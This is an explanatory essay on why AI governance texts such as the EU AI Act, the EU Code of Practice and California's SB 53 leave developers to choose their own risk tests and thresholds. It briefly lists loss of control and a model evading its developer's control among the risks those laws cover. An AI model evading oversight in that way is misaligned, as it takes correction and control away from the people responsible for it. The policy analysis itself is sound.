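# Why high-level AI governance principles are hard to put into practice

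## What do AI principles and codes ask of developers, and what do they leave out?

AI governance principles are general statements of what AI should respect or achieve, such as safety, fairness or transparency. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many of them since about 2016, and have more recently added promises, codes and laws for the firms that build the most capable models. Most of these documents tell developers to assess and reduce risk, but few specify how to assess it or what result would be good enough, so developers usually have to decide both themselves.

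For example, Article 55 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind ChatGPT) with "systemic risk". According to *Article 55*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, these developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

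Suppose a company has just trained a model of this size, and an engineer gets the job of meeting the duty before release. Article 55 leaves some fairly basic questions open:

- Which harms count? The model might help someone break into a hospital network, flood an election with false messages or grow a pathogen. If there are six weeks for testing, which comes first?
- What task can stand in for the harm, given that nobody can test a real attack on a real hospital?
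- Does the model take the test with its refusals switched on or off, with or without internet access, and with one attempt or a hundred?
- Should the engineer compare the result with what a novice could do alone, with what a search engine offers, or with an expert?
- What score is too high, and what must the company do then?
- Who can tell whether a half-right answer about virology is dangerous, and does that person have to come from outside the company?

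CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same complaint more mildly, saying that the Act is relatively vague on implementation and that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risk means in practice.

### From principle to procedure

It helps to sort governance documents by how much of the engineer's list they settle.

| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
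| Principle | An aim, with no test attached | AI systems should be safe |
| Commitment | Who promises to do what | A developer promises to assess severe risks before releasing a model |
| Code of practice | The steps of the work and the records to keep | The EU Code: identify risks, evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, report to the regulator |
| Harmonised standard | Technical requirements that the law accepts as meeting a duty | A European standard of October 2026 on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems |
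| Evaluation procedure | The task, the test conditions, the scoring, the threshold and the consequence | The model attempts 40 hacking tasks on a sealed network, refusals off, ten tries each; if it solves more than eight, the company withholds it until it has added stronger safeguards |

The numbers in the last row are invented. Two engineers given that row would run roughly the same test, while two given only the first row might test for different harms. A standard can also be much less specific than a procedure, since a company can manage the quality of its work very well without anyone having decided what score is too high.

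Whether a document is binding doesn't determine how detailed it is. Article 55 is binding law, yet it is hardly more specific than a principle. Of the 20 binding instruments surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), only five define general-purpose AI or an equivalent class, compared with nearly half of the non-binding guidance, strategies and proposals.

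### The documents and their legal force

The first wave of AI principles consisted of ethics guidelines, most of which appeared between 2016 and 2020. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 of them in a 2019 review. They found broad agreement on a few values, including transparency, fairness and avoiding harm, but much less agreement on what the values meant or how to implement them. The guidelines had no legal force. They addressed AI in general, as did the principles the G20 adopted in Osaka in 2019. According to Schwab and colleagues, the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 produced the first multilateral text to single out the most advanced systems.

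Companies then began to make their own promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and stop development or deployment if they could not keep a risk below the threshold. Each company would choose its own thresholds. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, calls these commitments voluntary and promised to build on them with binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems. Schwab and colleagues, who closed their survey on 30 July 2026, found binding British provisions in only two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. None of these provisions placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

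The EU's Code of Practice, also voluntary, followed in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to show developers how they could meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced that it would not sign. The duties in Article 55 of the Act apply to all developers whose models carry systemic risk, whether or not they signed the Code. The European Commission says only a small number of companies have such models. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, for instance by demanding information or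 access to a model, or by recalling the model.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, is binding law. It was the first US state statute aimed at developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers above a revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. However, each developer writes its own framework, so the law can require a company to publish its tests without specifying what they should be.

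### What signing the Code is worth

Commentators have sometimes overstated the Code's legal weight. CSET, for example, wrote in July 2025 that companies had a strong incentive to sign because the Code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code complied with the Act.

The Act does not go that far. Under Article 55(2), developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, confirms this reading and adds that the Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. CSET had also expected the Commission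 to adopt the Code through an implementing act, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, has since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Schwab and colleagues report that the power was removed because codes "have limited legal effect".

Signing the Code is still useful. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The lack of a presumption of compliance may seldom matter day to day. It would matter to a developer that carried out every step in the Code but chose a weak test, because the Commission could find a breach of Article 55 without first having to rebut a presumption that the developer had complied.

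### What the Code adds to Article 55

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers some practical guidance. It sets out a cycle that a developer must complete at least once before putting a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. According to CSET's summary, a developer following this chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

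Three terms are central to this cycle. A **model evaluation** is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. It may be a simple set of exam questions, a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. A **risk tier** is a level of capability or risk that triggers stated safeguards once a model reaches it, for example "can guide a person without training through the making of a known toxin". An **acceptance criterion** is the developer's rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a lorry approaching an old bridge, the evaluation is the weighbridge reading, the tiers are the weight classes, and the acceptance criterion is the rule on which classes may cross.

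Under the Code, the developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It also writes the acceptance criteria and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Much depends on the meaning of terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". The developer may estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers. The Code's example of a numerical estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y EUR" for the damage.

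CSET saw a benefit in having developers fix their criteria in advance, because a company then finds it harder to relax them as a release date approaches. That seems right, though it doesn't help if the criteria were too lenient from the start. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published a sample framework, based largely on the Code, for developers to adapt. It mixes example language with placeholder sections, as is natural in a template, and the Code likewise leaves signatories to fill in parts themselves.

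The Code therefore leaves engineers with three open questions. The first is which risks to prioritise. Four are compulsory, but the Code does not rank them against one another or against further risks that a developer may identify. The second is how to assess the risks, because the Code lists methods but does not define tests with pass marks. The third is what expertise is needed to design a test and judge its result.

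### How often other jurisdictions fill the gaps

Schwab and colleagues surveyed 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the EU. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to study places that host no frontier developer. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions.

The provisions specify who evaluates more often than any other part of the evaluation, partly because the survey counted only provisions that directed an identified actor to measure or check something. Forty-three provisions put the duty on the organisation that deploys a system, 40 on the developer and 30 on a national authority. Another 23 set up institutes, test facilities and the like without requiring anyone to evaluate anything. Ninety of the 136 provisions rely on self-assessment. Thirty allow for an independent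 third party, some only as an alternative to self-assessment.

The published counts on timing cover the related duty to assess systemic risk. Fewer than one in three of those provisions, 19 in all, apply to a model before its release, and only 14 of the 19 fall on a developer. The largest group, 31 provisions, covers the whole life of a system, and 19 of these assign the assessment to a public authority.

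The documents give developers little guidance on how to put them into practice. They name sixteen kinds of mechanism, from audits to red-teaming. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions, while human uplift testing appears in only two documents, the EU Code and a 2024 British government paper. The great majority of provisions name a mechanism without specifying a threshold, benchmark or failure condition. Similarly, none of the 127 prohibitions in the survey defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

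Very little of this is enforceable. Six of the 136 evaluation provisions are binding law, and only two of those require a model's developer to evaluate it: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. (The paper's abstract attributes such a duty only to the EU, but its detailed findings include Korea.) Non-binding texts can still put pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey covers what texts require, not what companies do, and its twenty jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the world. Binding and non-binding texts provide about equally little detail on what would count as passing an evaluation, which even a firm eager to comply needs to know.

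The texts also give priority to different risks. Among the provisions on systemic risk assessment, 29 concern risks that cut across many fields, 21 concern fundamental rights and 21 concern cyber risks. Loss of control appears in 11, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also appear in 11. Korea's binding law names none of the catastrophic risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess.

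Evaluators' expertise gets the least attention. The researchers recorded who performs each evaluation and whether that party is independent, but their coding scheme had no field for the evaluator's qualifications. The examples they describe mostly leave others to decide who is qualified. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects "suitably qualified external parties" to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers each year, and draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Regulators are themselves short of qualified people. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments struggle to supply the deep technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission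 to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruits technical specialists.

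## Why are the documents written in such general terms?

One explanation for the missing tests and thresholds is that general wording is the price of agreement. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who disagree about particular cases can still agree on general words.
2. General words do not settle particular cases.
3. So whoever applies the words to a case makes the rule that counts in practice.

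The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else, such as professional custom or a court, has already narrowed the choice. The argument mostly holds for AI, but it doesn't account for lawmakers sometimes choosing general wording on purpose, for decent reasons.

### Agreeing on general words

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the more varied the people who have to sign a document, the more abstract their common ground becomes. The paper calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally read them in different ways, depending on their politics and philosophy. For example, two people may agree that insurance should be fair, but one thinks each customer should pay for the risk they bring and the other thinks everyone should pay the same. Both can sign a declaration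 in favour of fairness without changing their minds.

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that phrases like "the benefit of humanity" win wide support because they commit nobody to very much. It contrasts them with some companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise, but it covers only one sector and many people reject it.

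The signatories may not fully agree even on the general words. Whittlestone and colleagues thought the similarity between lists of principles might be shallow and come from different groups reading the same papers and borrowing from one another. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon found in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* that public bodies, experts and private companies prioritize ethical principles differently, and that this affects the outcome of the debate.

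So disagreement is only one possible cause of general wording. Critics have accused companies of backing ethics initiatives to delay regulation, a charge that Mittelstadt finds hard to dismiss. Drafters may also not know what to write. The governments and companies at the Seoul summit presumably all opposed AI models that help people make nerve gas, but they had no test score known to show that a model could do it. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief from the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) even describe an "almost remarkable consensus" among international frameworks on the main steps, such as evaluating models, securing them and sharing information with governments.

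The reason a document is general matters because research can fill gaps in knowledge, but somebody has to decide a dispute over values. Setting a threshold usually involves both problems. For example, experiments might show how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but somebody would still have to decide how much help society should tolerate.

### Applying them to a case

Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a 2018 statement by the AI committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament. The committee called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors do, and it may be impossible to explain their results fully. A hospital that reads "full and satisfactory" strictly has to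 give up the more accurate diagnoses. Otherwise, someone has to decide how loosely to read the phrase, with no guidance from the committee's statement.

Here the aim of doing good conflicts with the aim of being able to explain decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues expect four other conflicts to be especially important:

- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy;
- making predictions more accurate, against treating people fairly and equally;
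- personalising services, against solidarity between citizens;
- automating tasks for convenience, against the dignity and self-realisation that people find in doing things themselves.

Some of these conflicts may be temporary. For example, researchers are trying to build models that are both accurate and easy to interpret. But anyone who wants to use the technology now must still make a trade-off or wait for the research. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, Whittlestone and colleagues want a political process with extensive public involvement, because they think cost-benefit figures often hide value judgements.

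Mittelstadt adds that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on the requirements derived from it. Suppose a committee agrees that AI should not cause harm. From this it derives the requirement that a model should not help novices make pathogens, and then decides that a model passes if it scores below 60% on a virology quiz. A biologist could accept the first two statements and still consider the quiz worthless, so each step needs its own justification.

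General words settle extreme cases. Driving past a school at 100 miles an hour is unreasonable by any interpretation, and a company that releases a powerful model without examining it has not assessed its risks. General words are harder to apply when a company has done some testing and wants to know whether it has done enough.

### Why doctors manage better with principles

Medicine also has very general principles, usually respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The AI ethics documents of the late 2010s largely converged on similar principles. Mittelstadt compares the two fields and finds four things that medicine had and AI development lacked.

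| | Medicine | AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which means they must put the patients' interests first | Companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and users have no comparable claim |
| Professional norms | Centuries of debate about what makes a good doctor, with detailed codes that the profession has revised after scandals | Practitioners from many disciplines, with short and rather theoretical codes |
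| Proven methods of translation | Ethics committees, hospital policies, licensing and precedents from earlier cases | Design methods that researchers had tried mostly in universities |
| Accountability | Malpractice law, and medical boards that can end a career | Expulsion from a professional society, which rarely stops anyone from working |

The norms and methods in the table took a long time to develop, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. Doctors today mostly follow institutional policies and precedents that already reflect the four principles, and seldom reason directly from the principles when treating someone. A doctor who has to "avoid harm" therefore chooses from a fairly narrow range of acceptable actions.

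AI developers in 2019 had far fewer constraints of this kind, so their own reading of a principle mattered much more. Mittelstadt also noted that signing a vague code required nothing of a company and could improve its reputation immediately.

The comparison is now partly out of date. The AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 have since given the largest developers legal duties, which narrows the gap in accountability. The gap in methods has narrowed less, because the new laws rarely specify a test. These developers still write the first version of the operative rule, but a regulator can now overrule it. Until a regulator does, a company with a product to launch has an obvious reason to read its duties leniently.

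### An experiment with a professional code

Even a general code might influence the people who apply it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing.

In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience were asked to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. Of these, 78 chosen at random read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, seven of them based on questions from an online forum for programmers, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

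The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Among the professionals, 84% of each group chose to stay late (41 of the 49 who had seen the code and 47 of the 56 who had not).

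This is weaker evidence against codes than it may sound. Participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do, and they could choose only from the options given. The sample was also small enough to miss a real effect. On another dilemma, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who had not, and even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to behave well, which may have an effect of its own.

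Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may explain some of the variation. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

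One result stood out, from a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an inspection. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but a vivid case might teach people more than a list of principles does.

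### The case for general wording

The Volkswagen scandal also shows what can go wrong with specific rules. Regulators had a precise emissions test, and the company built cars that could recognise it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as a stark example of a company gaming the rules.

In their chapter, Schuett and colleagues defend general wording for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They compare rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, with principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce. However, lawmakers can write a good rule only if they know what behaviour would reduce the risk, and Schuett and colleagues thought that lawmakers often didn't know this for frontier AI.

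Soder and Prović write that a very specific rule may be obsolete before it takes effect, while a vague one leaves companies unsure how to comply. They say EU lawmakers deliberately made the AI Act broad so that it wouldn't go out of date quickly, with duties to assess systemic risks and use "state-of-the-art" measures. The European standards bodies would normally have supplied the details, but that can take years. The Code, which its drafters completed in eleven months, was meant to fill the gap.

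Regulators also know less than developers. Schuett and colleagues give the example of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities in a test, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. The best technique can vary a lot between models, and the staff who built a model know most about what works on it. If a government prescribed one technique for every model, the test could underestimate the abilities of a dangerous model.

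Finally, a flexible duty lets a developer adopt a better safety method when it finds one. Under a detailed rule, the developer has little reason to look for one, because it must use the prescribed method anyway.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles are harder to enforce, can lead regulators to treat companies arbitrarily, and shift some responsibility to the companies, which can leave gaps in accountability.

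### When is a rule worth writing?

Cost is part of the reason for choosing general terms. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes commands by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. A standard in this sense is a loose command, such as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed, so it resembles a principle and is very different from a technical standard.

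Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but they are easier to use. Under a standard, everyone affected has to predict what the authority will decide, and then the authority has to decide it.

Suppose that a detailed rule on testing models for hacking ability costs 10 units more to write than a general duty would, and saves 1 unit each time a developer uses it. After *n* uses, the net saving is:

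net saving = (1 × *n*) − 10

The rule breaks even at its tenth use, which takes a year if five developers each release two models a year. If a new kind of model makes the test useless after six months, developers will have used the rule only five times, and writing it will have wasted 5 units.

A speed limit easily passes this test because it applies to millions of drivers every day and roads change slowly. Frontier AI, by contrast, has few developers and changes fast. According to Soder and Prović, the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at any one time, although about 33 models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold in mid-2025.

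But the result depends on the numbers chosen. Under a general duty, every developer has to work out for itself what an adequate hacking test looks like, and much of this work is duplicated across companies. If a shared rule saved 5 units per use instead of 1, it would recover its extra cost of 10 units after two uses. The example also ignores the harm from a bad test and assumes that a regulator could get a good rule by spending enough money. If nobody knows how to write the test, the rule will be bad even if the regulator spends the extra 10 units.

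Kaplow also separates the timing of a command from its level of detail, and develops this distinction further in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). The distinction helps describe what the AI Act and the Code do. A developer's safety framework may be detailed, and the Code requires the company to set its acceptance criteria in advance. In that respect, the framework resembles a rule that the company has written for itself.

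### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. They first ask how specific the requirement should be at most, which depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives fit the purpose and whether anyone can supervise the body that does the work.

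They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They concluded that duties to report information could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold some of it. They thought duties to evaluate models should stay general for now, even in voluntary technical standards, because evaluation was still "more art than science".

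For most requirements they recommend that governments start with binding principles, have regulators and independent third parties supervise companies closely, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge, the regime should probably include more rules. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly;
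- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be better if some of their assumptions turn out to be false. An important one is that regulators can judge what they can't prescribe. This is plausible up to a point, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. But a regulator reading a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, still needs some idea of what "enough" means, so leaving that threshold out of the law only postpones the decision.

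Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives could support either principles or rules, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle might also look for loopholes in a rule. Their answer is close supervision, so their first recommendation depends on the second and third. A government that adopts general duties but relies on companies to assess themselves has adopted only the easiest part of the proposal. Most of the evaluation provisions in Schwab and colleagues' survey rely on this kind of self-assessment.

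Regulation doesn't always become more specific with time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements but moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. However, Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military, whereas in AI the industry knows more than the regulators.

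### Why the EU Code has no performance indicators

The drafters of the EU Code, who included Schuett's co-author Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair, had to make this choice in practice. At one stage they planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's commitments. An indicator is a measurable sign of whether a company has kept a promise, such as the share of known attacks that a model's safeguards block (an invented example). By March 2025 they had dropped the idea. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had left indicators out, that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version.

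The announcement did not directly explain the general wording, but the aims and drafting principles that accompanied it suggest several reasons. The drafters wanted a simpler text. They also wanted measures that companies could not easily get around, so they tried to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the thing that matters. In the invented example, a company could improve its figure by testing the safeguards only against old and well-known attacks.

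In other principles, the drafters wanted the AI Office to improve its assessments as it learned more, and suggested that the Code could refer to sources that are kept up to date, such as incident databases and the Office's own guidance. They also wanted to recognise companies that achieve equal or better safety by a less burdensome method, but a fixed indicator could make this harder.

Yet the same principles called for specific measures, so that companies would know how to meet them. The final Code is specific mainly about procedure. Soder and Prović find it more prescriptive than the other international frameworks, with templates, timelines and requirements on what to test, when, and how to document the work. It also requires "state of the art" safety mitigations but, they note, doesn't describe which ones.

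Without even a crude indicator, outsiders have less to check and companies are harder to compare. A reporting commitment gives the AI Office more information, but the Office still has to decide whether the company's work was good enough. It needs people who can question a developer's work on technical grounds, and Soder and Prović name the Office's capacity and expertise as the first challenge in making the Code work.

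## How does a developer decide which risks come first?

The engineer with six weeks for testing needs a list of risks before choosing any tests. The Code's safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks and gives them a procedure for finding others.

### Drawing up the list

Under the procedure that Samwald and colleagues wrote, the developer starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Using these, it lists the risks from its model that could be systemic. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and sexual images of children. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

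Whatever it decides, it must add four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
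- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Any other risk has to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. It must have a significant impact, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Code also lists six features that can contribute to a finding that a risk is systemic, such as harm that happens fast or is hard to reverse, but it doesn't say how many of them are enough.

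Suppose the engineer finds that the new model gives lower marks to job applications with foreign-sounding names. Discrimination is a fundamental rights risk, so it goes on the first list. If thousands of employers use the model, the harm could be significant and widespread. But the company's model from three years ago did the same thing. One engineer might conclude that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and cross it off. Another might reply that employers only began to let a model reject applicants unsupervised when models became this capable, so the risk depends on the new capabilities. The developer can defend either answer because the Code doesn't specify which is correct.

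Each risk that a developer identifies as systemic adds work, because the developer must write scenarios for it and take it through the rest of the Code's cycle. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to find few risks beyond the four. But the developer must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, and should interpret the Code in good faith when in doubt. A risk outside the four is also slightly easier to deal with, because the developer may use other acceptance criteria where measurable risk tiers don't suit it.

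### Were fundamental rights pushed aside?

The short compulsory list was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. Tech Policy Press reports that the drafts had two categories of risk from the start, but that the third draft, of March 2025, relabelled the second from "additional" to "optional". The second category included risks to fundamental rights, sexual images of children, and intimate images published without consent.

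In *Civil society's urgent warning*, 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories (2025) objected to the Commission that the draft turned an investigation of risks into an optional selection by the companies. They argued that this could also weaken outside scrutiny, because external assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified.

Much of the disagreement is about the words "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call these words the core component of the definition. They urged the Commission to say that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On this reading, even a serious harm isn't systemic if older and weaker models cause it just as well.

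In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) calls this reading too narrow. The Act names fundamental rights in the same definition, and one of its recitals mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. CDT argues that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, because a popular model's faults end up in many products. It adds that some risks to rights do come from advanced capabilities. In one study it cites, larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did, yet could be more prejudiced against people who use it.

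*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the Act's definition itself. In finance, systemic risk usually means the breakdown of a whole system as failures spread from one institution to another. A single biased, widely used language model could similarly distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once, even if it weren't the most advanced model.

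I think the text supports each side on a different point. "Specific to" is a requirement, and the critics' reading gives it little effect. But the definition doesn't rank rights below security, and the drafters' test doesn't fully explain their own list. Hacker and colleagues note that large-scale manipulation can also come from a wide range of models, yet manipulation is one of the four risks on the list.

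The drafters, quoted by CDT, also argued that other laws would deal "better" with the optional risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a related explanation, that developers can't know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for harm to rights. CDT replies that the other laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model developer might not run one. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply to every product that contains a powerful model, and a company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to fix a fault in it.

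Defenders of a short list can also appeal to severity, but severity alone doesn't explain which risks the Code makes compulsory. The Code does tell readers to consider the probability and severity of harm when they interpret its risk lists, and a pandemic could do far more harm than a biased hiring tool. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the five risks with the highest average severity included concentration of power, reckless competition between developers and false information that models spread inadvertently. None of these three is on the compulsory list, although each may contribute to a risk that is.

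The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. It dropped the "optional" category, and every signatory now has to consider fundamental rights as one of five types of risk. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions them. A developer therefore can't ignore discrimination, but it can consider it and conclude that it isn't systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights. He also joined other members in alleging that the Commission had allowed late changes that weakened risk assessment.

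### California's numerical definition

California's Senate Bill 53 takes a different approach and puts numbers in the definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured; or
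- damaged or lost property worth over $1 billion.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes some cases, such as those involving information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

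The Californian definition's other conditions exclude many harms, though people often quote only the numbers. A model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants causes no single incident of the listed kind. Neither does a model that helps a campaign mislead voters, so the definition mostly excludes harmful manipulation, a risk the EU Code requires developers to assess. Even a $2 billion cyberattack might not count if a human hacker closely directed the model at each step, because the cyberattack clause applies only without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code clearly covers a model that makes such hackers much more effective.

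With these figures, two engineers can agree that an accident injuring ten people and destroying little property is below the threshold, whereas they could argue for weeks about whether it had a "significant impact". But the law doesn't specify how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk has to be, and each large developer defines its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose one. The figures also don't rank incidents above the minimum, since one that injures 60 people and one that kills a million both count as catastrophic.

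The number 50 also has no scientific basis. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the figure as more than 100 people. A legislature has to choose some threshold, and even a somewhat arbitrary one can be more useful than none.

### Why ranking is hard even with good will

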